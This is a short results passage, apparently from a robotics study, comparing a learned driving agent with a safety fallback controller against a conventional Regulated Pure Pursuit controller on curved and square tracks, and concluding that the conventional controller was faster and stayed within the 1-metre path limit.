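On the curved track, the agent with its fallback was 9% faster than the fallback alone. On the square track, the agent alone broke the 1-metre limit, and adding the fallback removed almost all of the agent's speed advantage. After each switch, the fallback controlled the robot for 12.45 seconds, in which it could cover only about 6 metres, and consecutive corners were at most 10 metres apart.

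Regulated Pure Pursuit, a conventional controller that involves no learning, was nearly twice as fast as the combined system on both tracks and stayed within 1 metre of the path. For this task, an operator would have done better with a good conventional controller than with an agent and a fallback.
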